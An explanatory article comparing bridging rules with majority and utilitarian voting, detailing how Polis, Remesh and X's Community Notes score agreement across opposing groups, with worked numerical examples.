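# Bridging rules for group decisions, compared with majority and utilitarian rules

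## What is a bridging rule?

A bridging rule ranks or selects options for a group by their support among people who otherwise disagree. The two main alternatives are much older. Majority rule picks whichever of two options more voters prefer, and a utilitarian rule picks the option with the largest sum of individual benefits. Most methods called bridging rules run on software. The social network X, formerly Twitter, uses one to decide which user-written corrections appear under posts, and the consultation platforms Polis and Remesh use others to find comments that opposing camps both accept. Some constitutions apply a similar idea by requiring several regions or communities to consent to a change.

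An option that everybody likes best wins under all three kinds of rule. The rules favor different options when voters fall into camps, and how much their results differ depends partly on what the ballot lets people express.

### Ballots and rules

Much of the vocabulary comes from social choice theory, the study of how individual votes or interests combine into a collective decision. An option is anything a group can choose or rank, such as a candidate, a policy, or a comment in a public consultation. On an approval ballot, voters mark each option as approved or not approved. They may approve as many options as they like, and the ballot doesn't record which of these they like best. An option's approval rate is the share of a group, or of everyone, that approves it.

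Majority rule is straightforward with two options. With three or more, the usual extension compares the options in pairs, a method that Ramon Llull proposed in the Middle Ages and the French thinker Condorcet advocated in the eighteenth century. These comparisons can form a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the standard example: a third of a group prefers x to y to z, another third y to z to x, and the rest z to x to y. Majorities of two thirds then prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, so no option beats both of the others.

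A utilitarian rule never produces a cycle, because it ranks options by a number, their total benefit. But it needs more information, because adding up benefits requires knowing how much each person gains or loses, in units that mean the same for everyone. The economist Kenneth Arrow held that such comparisons between people have no meaning, though many later theorists have been more willing to make them. Using approval ballots hides this problem without solving it, because each approval counts as one unit of benefit, whoever casts it. The utilitarian rule then becomes approval voting, under which the option with the most approvals wins.

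Bridging rules can let a group act despite a fair number of objectors, provided that the objectors do not all come from the same camp. They are less strict than a unanimity rule, which gives every member a veto.

That last proviso is an intuition, and researchers have proposed several competing ways to make it exact. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, observe that nobody had yet given bridging a fully rigorous definition, although platforms had used it for years. They break the intuition into two principles. The first, approval, is that an option with more approvers bridges better, other things equal. The second, pluralism, is that when two options have equally many approvers, the better bridge is the one whose approvers disagree more with each other about everything else. Approval voting follows the approval principle but ignores pluralism.

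### A worked example

Suppose a hundred voters must choose one of three options, X, Y and Z. Sixty value the options at 4, 3 and 1, respectively. The other forty value them at 0, 3 and 10.

| Option | Value to each of the 60 | Value to each of the 40 | Sum | Lowest value to anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 0 | 240 | 0 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 300 | 3 |
| Z | 1 | 10 | 460 | 1 |

Majority rule picks X, which sixty voters prefer to both Y and Z, but the other forty get nothing from it. The utilitarian rule picks Z because it has the highest total, 460, compared with 300 for Y and 240 for X, but Z gives the sixty only 1 each. Y wins under neither rule, though it is the only option worth at least 3 to everyone.

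Under majority rule, X would win even if the forty valued Z at a thousand, because the rule doesn't count how strongly voters feel. Under the utilitarian rule, the winner depends on that number. If the forty valued Z at 5 instead of 10, its sum would fall to 260 and Y would win. A utilitarian therefore has to trust the values that voters report, and voters who know that the rule adds them up have a reason to exaggerate.

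One could pick Y directly by choosing the option whose lowest value to anyone is highest. Social choice theorists call this rule maximin and associate it with the philosopher John Rawls. It also requires comparing people to tell who is worst off, but not comparing the sizes of their gains and losses. Bridging rules are similar in spirit, but the usual ones work with approvals instead of welfare, and with camps instead of individuals.

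To apply a bridging rule here, treat the sixty and the forty as two groups and assume that people approve whatever is worth at least 3 to them. All of the sixty and none of the forty then approve X, while all of the forty and none of the sixty approve Z. Everyone approves Y, which makes it the bridging choice on any sensible scoring. But plain approval voting also selects Y, by 100 approvals to 60 and 40. The result therefore comes from the approval ballots, which don't record that the forty care a great deal about Z, rather than from the bridging rule. It also depends on the approval threshold. If people approve only what is worth at least 4 to them, X gets 60 approvals, Z gets 40 and Y gets none, even though Y is worth as much to everyone as before.

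With a different pair of proposals, bridging and approval voting choose different winners. Suppose that, in the same two groups, all sixty members of the larger group approve the first proposal and nobody in the smaller group does, while half of each group approves the second. The first gets 60 approvals and the second gets 30 plus 20, or 50. Approval voting picks the first. Majority rule does too, if voters who approve only one of the proposals prefer it and the rest are indifferent, because thirty voters then prefer the first and twenty prefer the second. A bridging rule picks the second, because half of each group approves it, while nobody in the smaller group approves the first. It is debatable whether that is the better choice, since half the population does not approve of the winner and ten more people approve of the losing proposal.

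### Where the term comes from

The name is recent. Aviv Ovadya, then a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, used the phrase "bridging-based ranking" in a February blog post, *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?* (2022), and expanded it three months later into a report, *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022). The report criticized engagement ranking, the practice of ordering posts by how many reactions they get or are predicted to get. It had little to do with elections. Ovadya argued that sensational and divisive material attracts attention, and that a feed that rewards attention gives politicians and journalists a reason to produce more of it. (Researchers disagree about how much division feeds cause, as Ovadya acknowledged.) A bridging feed would instead reward content that leads to "positive interactions across diverse audiences".

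Ovadya's example has two parties, green and blue, and a handful of posts. An engagement ranking shows a green reader the posts that other greens liked, regardless of what blues thought of them. The bridging ranking starts with the one post that members of both parties liked, even though its author is not a green, and ends with the most divisive post.

Bridging systems existed before the name did. YourView, a non-profit forum that ran in Australia before the 2013 federal election, gave participants a credibility score that rose when people who disagreed with them on an issue supported their comments. Polis was already sorting comments by agreement across opinion groups, and Twitter engineers were building the algorithm behind Birdwatch, the crowd fact-checking programme that later became Community Notes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) write in *Birdwatch* that "a nascent field" coined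 the term while their own work was under way. Ovadya's report lists Birdwatch and Polis among its early examples, along with the United Nations' use of Remesh in Libya and what appeared to be experiments with comment ranking at Facebook.

The next year, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) generalized the idea in *Bridging Systems*, applying it to three domains. Recommender systems choose what a social media user sees. Collective response systems, such as Polis, gather the views of large groups and show which ones have wide support. In facilitated deliberation, a human moderator helps a small group, often a random sample of citizens, work through a contested policy. According to the paper, all three direct people's limited attention and so can reward or discourage attempts to reach the other side. Sociologists had long used the word "bridging" for ties between people who differ, as opposed to "bonding"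 ties between people who are alike.

Ovadya and Thorburn call a system bridging to the extent that it increases "mutual understanding and trust across divides". The same feed can be more or less bridging, depending on how its designers set the weights. Platforms cannot measure this effect from votes, so designers use a stand-in that Ovadya and Thorburn call diverse approval. An item has diverse approval when people who would normally disagree with its author, or with each other, approve it. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), an account of a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, describes diverse approval as the most common way to put the goal into practice.

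Choosing options with diverse approval may not achieve the goal that approval stands in for. Ovadya and Thorburn themselves call the evidence for diverse approval limited, and they worry that it might reward shallow material, such as cat pictures, that people of every persuasion like. A bridging rule for group decisions measures the pattern of approval. Experiments are needed to find out whether choosing by that pattern also makes people trust each other more.

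### Individuals, groups and compromises

People use "common ground" for several different things, and a rule that finds one of them may miss the others.

A bridging rule measures agreement between groups, so its result depends on who approves a proposal as well as how many do. Suppose that 90 of 100 voters approve a proposal, and that the voters form a group of 90 and a group of 10. If the 10 objectors are the whole of the smaller group, the proposal has full support in one group and none in the other. If 9 of the objectors belong to the larger group and 1 to the smaller, it has 90 percent support in both. The overall approval rate is 90 percent either way, but a bridging rule rates the proposal low in the first case and high in the second.

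Polis deliberately builds this into its scoring to counter the tyranny of the majority. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, which documents the scoring, explains that one small group united against a comment can keep the comment's score low even if all other groups support it unanimously. The result depends heavily on how the groups are drawn, and the same document notes that scores can vary significantly with the method. If the ten are put in the same group as the ninety, their objection is only a tenth of the vote. Remesh usually uses groups defined in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians, whereas Polis finds them in the votes. Community Notes has no separate groups and instead places raters along a continuous scale of viewpoint. Each of these choices is partly a judgement about which disagreements deserve protection.

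A bridging option can be a compromise that nobody ranks first, but it doesn't have to be. Y in the worked example is such a compromise, because the sixty prefer X and the forty prefer Z. But a correction pointing out that a photograph is ten years old may be exactly what both political camps would have written, so neither gives anything up. A compromise can also fail to bridge. If voters approve only their favourites, as in the case where the bar was set at 4, a rule that reads approval ballots cannot detect Y.

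Majority rule can also choose a compromise. If three camps of 40, 35 and 25 voters have different favourites but all rank the same fourth option second, that option beats the three favourites in head-to-head votes by 60 to 40, 65 to 35 and 75 to 25. In the worked example, majority rule fails to choose the compromise because one camp is larger than all the others together and can carry its own favourite.

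### Ranking and thresholds

A bridging score can serve two purposes, one of which is ranking. Polis and Remesh use theirs to rank comments from the broadest support across groups to the narrowest. Some comment always ranks first, even if its score is poor. In a deeply divided group, the top comment may have the approval of just a third of each camp, and a reader who sees only the ranking could mistake it for a consensus.

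X states that it shows a Community Note publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. The algorithm turns the ratings into a score, and the note appears only if the score is high enough. According to Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, the threshold is 0.40 on the algorithm's own scale, which is not a percentage of votes. A note that scores −0.08 or lower is marked as not helpful. A note that scores between the two thresholds stays unresolved and does not appear on the post.

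In the worked example, ranking the options by the lowest value each gives to anyone puts Y first, with 3. Y also passes a threshold of 3, but no option passes a threshold of 4, so the group keeps whatever it had before. Threshold rules thus need a default, and they favour it. Supermajority rules do the same, since they require, say, two thirds of the votes for a change and otherwise leave things as they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this bias may be justified when there is good reason to presume in favour of one side, as with the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial. For a fact-checking system, the default is to show no correction, which makes sense if a bad correction does more harm than a missing one. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) defends the threshold on the grounds that a correction is meant to persuade, and that asking people of differing views whether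 they found it useful tests this directly.

The drawback of bridging is lower coverage. Bertani and colleagues report that only about 13 percent of the posts for which someone has written a note ever display one. They attribute this to the scarcity of ratings, so bridging should not be blamed for the whole shortfall. But they also describe the system as trading coverage for broader agreement, and in their data the bridging algorithm settled the status of a smaller share of notes than the previous rule did.

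That earlier rule also used a threshold. A note needed 84 percent of its ratings to be helpful, which is why Wojcik and colleagues call it a supermajority rule. Writers on Community Notes often call it majority rule, but it required far more than a bare majority and did not compare notes in pairs. It also did not check who gave the helpful ratings, so a note could pass on the votes of one political side if that side supplied most of the raters.

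## How do Polis and Remesh score common ground?

Polis groups participants by how they vote, then scores a comment by multiplying the groups' approval rates. Remesh usually sets its groups in advance and uses the lowest approval rate among them as the score.

### How Polis finds groups

A Polis consultation starts with a question and some seed comments from the organizer. Participants see one comment at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to comments, but they can add their own, in up to 140 characters, for others to vote on. The organizer decides whether new comments appear immediately or only after approval.

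Polis keeps the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each comment. It records agree as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0, according to *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), the development team's own account of the method. Much of the table can be empty. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations and found two kinds. In those with a list of comments short enough to finish, the median participant voted on 93 percent of the available comments. In open-ended conversations, the median participant voted on 15 percent.

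Polis fills in each missing vote with the comment's average vote. If 80 people agree with a comment and 20 disagree, the average is 0.6, and everyone who hasn't voted on it gets 0.6. The software generally leaves out people with fewer than seven votes, a cutoff that the developers admit is somewhat arbitrary.

Polis then applies principal component analysis, a standard method for compressing a table with many columns into a few. It finds the direction along which participants' votes vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Polis keeps these two directions and uses them to place each participant on a flat map, where people who vote alike are close together. In a Taiwanese consultation about Uber, the main direction separated the company's supporters from its opponents. According to Small and colleagues, it captured 22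 percent of the variation in the votes and the second direction captured 6.2 percent, so the map left out more than two thirds of the variation.

Filling gaps with averages also pulls less active participants towards the centre. The method measures each vote as a deviation from the comment's average, so a filled-in vote counts as zero and doesn't move the participant away from the centre. Polis compensates by multiplying a participant's distance from the centre by the square root of C/c, where C is the number of comments and c is the number that the participant voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 comments is therefore placed twice as far from the centre as they would otherwise be. The developers call this somewhat ad hoc. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) raises the more basic objection that principal component analysis was not designed for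 yes-or-no data.

Polis forms the groups with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into k clusters. The algorithm places k centres on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Polis tries every k from two to five and keeps the one with the highest silhouette coefficient, which measures how similar participants are to their own cluster compared with the others.

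Polis always divides participants into at least two groups, even if they have no real camps. This does little harm to the ranking of comments if the groups vote alike, because the product of two equal approval rates is the rate squared, and squaring doesn't change the order.

A more serious problem is that the groups depend on the history of the conversation, because Polis recalculates them as votes arrive and starts each calculation from the result of the one before. Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups from the votes Polis exports. A fresh calculation on the final votes gave the same number of groups in 70 of 112 conversations, more groups in 33 and fewer in 9. Polis had reported exactly two groups in about three quarters of the conversations. Gelauff claims only that the new groups are different, not that they are better.

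### The product rule

Once it has the groups, Polis estimates each group's approval rate for a comment as

(A + 1) / (N + 2),

where A is the number of group members who agreed with the comment and N is the number who voted on it. The comment's bridging score is the product of these rates over all groups. The added 1 and 2 smooth the estimate when there are few votes. A comment with no votes gets a rate of one half, and a comment with a single agreement gets two thirds instead of 100 percent. A pass counts as a vote but not as an agreement, so it lowers the rate as much as a disagreement does.

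Only recorded votes enter this formula. The averages that Polis fills in affect the score indirectly, by influencing who ends up in which group. One recorded vote is automatic, however: Polis counts the author of a comment as agreeing with it. Gelauff predicted authors' views from their other votes and found that, in 18.5 percent of the cases with enough data, the author would probably have disagreed. (People may submit a view that they don't hold to see what others think of it.)

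Because the score multiplies the groups' estimated rates of agreement, one group can keep a comment's score low by voting against it, but smoothing weakens this protection when the group has cast few votes. Suppose all 90 members of a large group agree with a comment. If all ten members of a small group vote against it, the small group's estimated rate is 1/12 and the score is about 0.08. If only three of the ten have voted, all against, the estimated rate is 1/5 and the score is about 0.20, roughly the same score as a comment that 44 percent of each group approves.

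The score also depends on how many groups there are. Ignoring smoothing, suppose that 90 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B approve one comment, while 65 percent of both groups approve another. The products are 0.45 and about 0.42, so the first comment ranks higher. Now suppose that the software divides B into two groups, each with the same approval rates as B. The first comment's score falls to 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.225, and the second's to 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65, or about 0.275, so the second now ranks higher although nobody has changed a vote. Gelauff's recalculation changed the number of groups often enough that this could well happen in practice. Blair and colleagues object to relying on a single split and propose rules that average over many.

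Polis reports also list "representative" comments for each group, which are the ones that set the group apart. Polis finds them by comparing how likely the group's members are to vote a certain way with how likely everyone else is. They are easy to confuse with bridging comments. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes them as comments likely to appeal across clusters, which is nearly the opposite of what the formula selects.

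### Which comments Polis shows

In a long conversation, most people will never see most comments, so the choice of what to show them matters. Polis picks each participant's next comment at random, but with unequal odds. A comment's chance of appearing is proportional to its priority:

priority = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−N/5))]²

Here a is the smoothed share of all voters who agreed, p is the smoothed share who passed, and N is the number of votes so far. E, for extremity, is how far from the centre of the map a participant would be if they had voted only on this comment. Comments that divide people have a high E, and showing them helps to place participants on the map. The last factor favours new comments, and is 9 for a comment without votes, 5 after five votes and 3 after ten.

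Comments that people agree with get much higher priority than comments they disagree with. Gelauff compared two comments with the same extremity and ten votes each, where everyone agreed with one and disagreed with the other. The first comment had 121 times the priority of the second. With thirty votes each, the ratio is 961. A few early passes can also keep a comment out of sight for a long time.

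This does not fit well with the purpose of the score, because the a in the formula is the agreement rate among all voters, with no adjustment for groups. If most of the early voters come from one camp, comments that only the other camp likes will rank low. A comment with broad appeal may also rank low if its first few voters happen to disagree with it. The product rule can then score such comments only on the few votes they have.

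How much this matters in practice is unknown. In Gelauff's data, 81.7 percent of the comments with at least ten votes from people other than the author drew more agreement than disagreement, but that may simply be because people write comments that others are likely to accept. Between March 2025 and July 2026, a software bug gave every comment the same priority, as Polis had done by design until January 2018. Gelauff suggests comparing conversations from the bug period with others, which may help settle the question, but has not yet done so.

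### How Remesh scores responses

On Remesh, a moderator leads participants through a sequence of messages, poll questions and open-ended prompts, which the company calls a collective dialogue. People answer a prompt in their own words, then evaluate other people's answers by saying whether they agree with an answer and choosing which of two answers they prefer. According to Remesh's *Hidden Insights*, each participant sees eight to ten randomly selected answers. In a dialogue with 250 participants, ten answers would be 4 percent of the total.

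A model predicts the remaining votes. Konya, Qiu and colleagues describe one in *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*. It combines a large language model with a latent factor model, which describes each participant and each response by a few numbers and predicts agreement from how well the two sets of numbers match. The language model adds information from each response's wording, so the system can apply what it has learned from other responses, even ones in another language.

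Remesh relies on these predictions more directly than Polis relies on its averages. It calculates each group's approval rate from both recorded and predicted votes, so a group's 60 percent approval may be based mostly on predicted votes. If the model predicts a group's votes incorrectly, the bridging score is wrong even when participants are grouped correctly.

The groups come from questions that participants answer as they join, for instance about their age, religion or political party. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, used such groups to find points of agreement among the US public on how AI assistants should behave. They scored each response by the minimum rule:

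score = min(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ),

where a₁ to aₙ are the approval rates in the n groups. Unlike the groups in Polis, these can overlap, since everyone has an age as well as a religion.

One prompt in that project was about how an AI should answer questions about vaccines when there is no medical consensus. Two responses each had 55 percent approval overall. The first was that the AI should give only information from the American Medical Association. It had 62 percent approval among people aged 55 and over, but 46 percent among those under 34. The second was that the AI should acknowledge the debate and set out the arguments. It had at least 51 percent approval in every age, religious and gender group. Under the minimum rule, applied to those groups, the second response scores 0.51 and the first 0.46.

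Adding groups can lower a minimum but never raise it. According to *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, the organizers of the Israeli and Palestinian project worried that with many demographic groups, a single low prediction, perhaps a mistaken one, could exclude a response that bridged the division they cared about. They therefore made a second list with the Community Notes algorithm and kept any response on either list. Random error makes the problem worse, because the lowest of many imprecise estimates tends to be too low even if each estimate is right on average. Small groups usually have the least precise estimates.

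The minimum rule still had a clear advantage in that project, because the organizers expected unequal numbers from each side and did not want to turn people away to even them out. The rule treats each group's approval rate equally, however many members take part. Setting the groups in advance also makes it easier to show each side that the other cannot outvote it. But organizers can only protect groups they have thought to ask about, whereas clustering may find a division that nobody expected.

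Either score works with either kind of group. Konya, Schirch and their co-authors point out that Remesh could use groups found from the votes, and that the Polis score could replace the minimum.

### Where the two scores differ

Take a group of 60 and a group of 40, and leave out smoothing to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Comment | Approvers among the 60 | Approvers among the 40 | Total | Minimum rule | Product rule |
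|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 57 (95%) | 4 (10%) | 61 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| Y | 33 (55%) | 22 (55%) | 55 | 0.55 | about 0.30 |

Total approval favours X, while both bridging rules strongly favour Y. If everyone votes, smoothing barely changes the products, which become about 0.11 for X and 0.30 for Y.

The bridging rules disagree if X becomes somewhat more popular in the smaller group. If 13 of the 40 people there approve of X instead of 4, its approval rate in that group is 32.5 percent and its product is about 0.31, just above Y's. X then wins under the product rule, although most of the smaller group still doesn't approve of it. Under the minimum rule, X would need 23 approvers in that group to beat Y. Unlike the minimum rule, the product rule lets high approval in one group make up for low approval in another.

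The minimum rule can discard information for the same reason. If all 60 members of the larger group approved Y, instead of 33, Y's minimum would still be 0.55, but its product would rise from about 0.30 to 0.55.

Blair and colleagues isolate the disagreement with a different example, which has one group of 70 people and another of 30. They keep the total at 60 approvers and vary only how many come from each group.

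| Approvers among the 70 | Approvers among the 30 | Minimum rule | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (60%) | 18 (60%) | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 30 (43%) | 30 (100%) | 0.43 | 0.43 |

With 60 approvers, the minimum rule gives its highest score when both groups approve at the same rate, 60 percent, because any other division lowers one group's rate. Blair and colleagues call this principle proportionality, because each group supplies approvers in proportion to its size.

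For a given total number of approvers, the product rule gives its highest score when half come from each group. With x approvers in the larger group and y in the smaller, the score is (x/70) × (y/30), or xy/2,100. Since the group sizes are fixed, ranking comments by this score is the same as ranking them by xy, the number of pairs with one approver from each group. There are 42 × 18 = 756 such pairs in the first case and 30 × 30 = 900 in the second. Blair and colleagues call this principle connectivity, and think of each pair as a connection that the comment creates between the groups.

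Connectivity lets members of a small group raise a comment's score by uniting behind it, even if most of the larger group doesn't approve. In the second row of the table, 40 of the 70 don't approve of the comment that wins under the product rule. If the groups had 90 and 10 members, 60 approvers would produce the highest score if they included all 10 members of the small group and 50 of the larger one. The risk for the small group is that strong support in the larger group also raises the score, as it did when X won with 13 approvers out of 40.

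Proportionality protects a small group more firmly, because a comment can never score higher than that group's approval rate. But once that rate is above the larger group's, further approval from the small group adds nothing to the score. Each member of a small group can also affect the score more than a member of a large group can. In groups of 90 and 10, one person who stops approving lowers the rate by about 1 percentage point in the large group and by 10 in the small group. If the small group has the lower rate, the comment's score falls by the same 10 points.

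## How does Community Notes find agreement without naming groups?

Community Notes infers a scale of viewpoint from the ratings alone and places both raters and notes on it. It then scores each note by the support that these positions don't explain.

### The model

Community Notes starts with a table of ratings that has a row for each rater and a column for each note. A helpful rating counts as 1, an unhelpful one as 0, and a "somewhat helpful" one, an option added later, as 0.5. The table is mostly empty. In the pilot data that Wojcik and colleagues used to build the algorithm, the median note had 4 ratings and the median rater had rated 8 notes. Polis fills such gaps with averages, but Community Notes fits its model only to recorded ratings.

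The method is matrix factorization, which describes each rater and each note by a few numbers, much as Remesh's model does. It became famous through the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict how people would rate films, as *Gaming Consensus* (2026) recounts. The version in Community Notes predicts the rating that rater u gives to note n as

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is a global constant that reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful. The rater's leniency, iᵤ, is how much more readily this rater does so than others. The note's intercept, iₙ, is its bridging score. The viewpoint factors of the rater and the note are fᵤ and fₙ. Their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.

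Community Notes uses only the intercept, which is the same for all readers, whereas a film service would use the whole prediction to estimate what each subscriber will like.

The algorithm estimates all these numbers together. It starts from rough values and adjusts them repeatedly to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = Σ(rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + Σiᵤ² + Σiₙ²) + 0.03 × (Σfᵤ² + Σfₙ²).

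The first sum measures how wrong the predictions are across all recorded ratings. The other terms are penalties that keep the numbers close to zero unless other values fit the ratings clearly better. They matter most for notes and raters with few ratings. Bertani and colleagues and *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) use the same two penalties, 0.15 and 0.03, in their reproductions of the algorithm.

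The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors because the same ratings often have two possible explanations. If ten people on the left all rate a note as helpful, it may be a good note or just a left-wing one. Both explanations fit the ten ratings equally well, so the model favors viewpoint, which has the smaller penalty. Viewpoint can't explain the ratings if people on the right also rate the note as helpful, because a factor that raises the predicted ratings on one side of zero lowers them on the other. Only the intercept can raise both. Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty on intercepts because they considered showing a bad note worse than missing a good one.

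### A worked example with three notes

Suppose the algorithm has already estimated the raters' parameters. Raters on side A have a factor of +1, those on side B have −1, and nobody is unusually lenient or strict. The global constant is 0.2. The only unknowns left are each note's intercept and factor, and minimizing the loss gives the values in this table.

| Note | Helpful ratings from side A | Helpful ratings from side B | Share helpful | Intercept | Factor | Reaches 0.40? |
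|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 80% | 0.30 | 0.50 | No |
| 2 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0.50 | 0.00 | Yes |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | no raters | 100% | 0.13 | 0.67 | No |

Only the note that both sides moderately like reaches the publication threshold, although it has the lowest share of helpful ratings. The old supermajority rule, which required 84 percent, would have shown only the third note.

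When both sides have rated a note, the intercept is roughly the average of the two sides' approval rates, minus the global constant. For the first note, that is (1.0 + 0)/2 − 0.2, or 0.30. Side A supplied four times as many raters, but that doesn't affect the intercept. The factor is half the gap between the two rates.

The third note's ratings determine only the sum of its intercept and factor, which should be about 0.8. The penalties split this total one to five, giving an intercept of 0.13, and a thousand more ratings of the same kind would not change that. With equal penalties, the intercept and the factor would each be about 0.40, which would put the note at the threshold.

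The leniency term similarly corrects for differences between individual raters, so a helpful rating from someone who finds almost every note helpful raises a note's intercept less than one from a strict rater.

The example also exposes a weakness. Because the intercept averages the two sides, strong support on one side can make up for opposition on the other. If all ten raters on side A but only four of the ten on side B find a note helpful, its intercept is 0.50, the same as the second note's, even though most of side B rejects it. The minimum rule would score this note 0.40 and the second note 0.70, and the product rule would score them 0.40 and 0.49, ignoring smoothing. In this simplified setting, the intercept protects the less enthusiastic side less than either rule that Remesh and Polis use.

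The protection against one-sided ratings also relies on the raters having similar factors. Suppose that five of the third note's ten raters have a factor of 0.25 instead of 1, so they are only slightly on side A. These moderates like the note as much as the partisans do, so viewpoint no longer seems to explain the ratings, and the intercept rises to 0.76. The note would pass without any ratings from side B. This may be the right result if side B would have liked the note too, but the model is extrapolating from side A's ratings.

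### Filters and extra checks

The 2022 algorithm fits the model twice. The first fit includes notes with at least five ratings and raters with at least ten, which left 7,088 notes and 3,261 raters in the pilot data. The algorithm uses the results, including a provisional status for each note, to decide which raters to keep. At least 66 percent of a person's early ratings must match the provisional status. A rating is early if it is among the first five on a note and comes within 48 hours of the note's publication to contributors. Counting only early ratings prevents people from improving their record by copying a known result. Raters who also write notes need at least five times as many helpful notes as unhelpful ones, and an average intercept of at least 0.05. The algorithm discards everyone else's ratings and fits the model again. In the pilot, these filters removed about half of the raters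 and half of the ratings.

The filters may remove careless or hostile raters, but because they check for agreement with the first result, they could also remove a careful rater with an unusual viewpoint. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that raters who pass all count equally once the model has allowed for their viewpoint. They propose adding another number for each rater to measure the quality of that person's ratings.

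X has since added many more checks. Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), which records the ranking documentation as of 1 March 2025, describes one based on the tags raters use to explain their ratings. If the tag "Incorrect" is surprisingly common among raters the model didn't predict would use it, the note must meet a higher threshold. A strong enough signal blocks the note.

Another check fits a separate model to find notes that raters of differing viewpoints consider harassment or abuse. Each time someone rates such a note as helpful, that rating cancels ten correct early ratings in the calculation of their own score, according to *contributor scores*, a page of X's documentation as it stood in September 2024.

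One of the newer checks does sort raters into two groups by splitting the continuous scale of factors at zero, however close to zero a rater may be. Since 28 February 2025, Community Notes has marked a note as not helpful if raters with positive factors and raters with negative factors both mostly reject it. Each group must have at least three raters and an average rating of 0.4 or less, and the mean of the two averages must be 0.3 or less. The check is meant to spare contributors from seeing weak proposals.

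X also runs the model on different parts of the data. The Core model covers notes rated mainly in places where the programme is well established, such as the United States, and the Expansion model covers places where the programme started recently. Topic models cover single subjects and don't use the rater filter, because it would leave them with too few ratings.

*Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) lists further conditions in X's 2026 system. A note must have a minimum number of net helpful ratings, and its factor must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. In the worked example, the third note's factor would be well outside this range, and the first note's would be right at the limit. The one-sided note with an intercept of 0.76 would pass, since its factor is only 0.05. *Gaming Consensus* mentions defences against coordinated groups of raters, predictions of whether a note will lose its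 status, and a waiting period in which a provisionally helpful note gathers more ratings.

Despite these additions, the intercept still largely separates the notes X publishes from those it rejects. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted a one-dimensional model to the public ratings and compared its intercepts with X's decisions. In a random pair of one published and one rejected note, the published note had the higher intercept 99.3 percent of the time. The figure was 88 percent when they compared published notes with all others, including the many unresolved ones.

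### Is one viewpoint dimension enough?

Wojcik and colleagues tried giving each rater and note a second viewpoint factor. The model's error on ratings left out of training fell only from 0.076 to 0.073, and the results became harder to interpret and reproduce. They settled on one factor and expected to add more as the number of contributors grew. According to X's documentation, the model still uses one factor "to avoid overfitting" (fitting accidents in the data instead of lasting patterns), and X expects to add more with more data.

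That reason was stronger in 2022, when the pilot model used 124,241 ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos had 212.9 million in June 2026, about 1,700 times as many. X may still have practical reasons to hesitate, because adding a second dimension would change the intercepts of existing notes. X might then have to choose new thresholds and explain why some notes had appeared or disappeared.

Extending the worked example shows how a second dimension could change whether a note passes. Suppose that raters differ in politics and, independently, in how far they trust public institutions. Twenty people rate a note that cites a health agency. The 16 who trust institutions, half of them on the left and half on the right, find it helpful. The other 4, also evenly divided between left and right, do not. If the model has only a political dimension, support is 80 percent on both sides, and the note passes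 with an intercept of 0.60. If the model also has a dimension for trust, everyone on one side of that dimension supports the note and everyone on the other opposes it, as with the first note in the table, so its intercept is 0.30 and it fails.

If equal numbers of people on each side of the trust divide had rated the note, its intercept would have been 0.30 in both models. The effect of adding a second dimension therefore depends on who rates the note, and it doesn't always let more notes through.

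*Two Fault Lines* tests whether real Community Notes ratings have a second dimension. Andreou and Sirivianos took X's public ratings of 14 June 2026, which covered 2.33 million notes and 1.07 million raters after filtering, and gave each rater and note two factors instead of one. To find out how many dimensions the data support, they hid 2 percent of the ratings and measured how well models with different numbers of factors predicted them. They mainly used a smaller release from 5 July for this comparison, with 55.7 million ratings, because X no longer offered the June file.

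| Viewpoint dimensions | Typical prediction error (ratings run from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3771 |
| 1 | 0.3085 |
| 2 | 0.2899 |
| 3 | 0.2892 |

The second dimension reduced the error by about a quarter as much as the first, and the third hardly helped. Andreou and Sirivianos found a similar gain from the second dimension when they compared models with up to two dimensions on the June ratings, which they later lost access to.

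Predicting hidden ratings is a better test of a model's dimensions than the more familiar measure, how much variation each dimension accounts for. When Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled the ratings at random, a two-dimensional model still split the variation about equally between its dimensions, but it predicted hidden ratings no better than a model with no dimensions.

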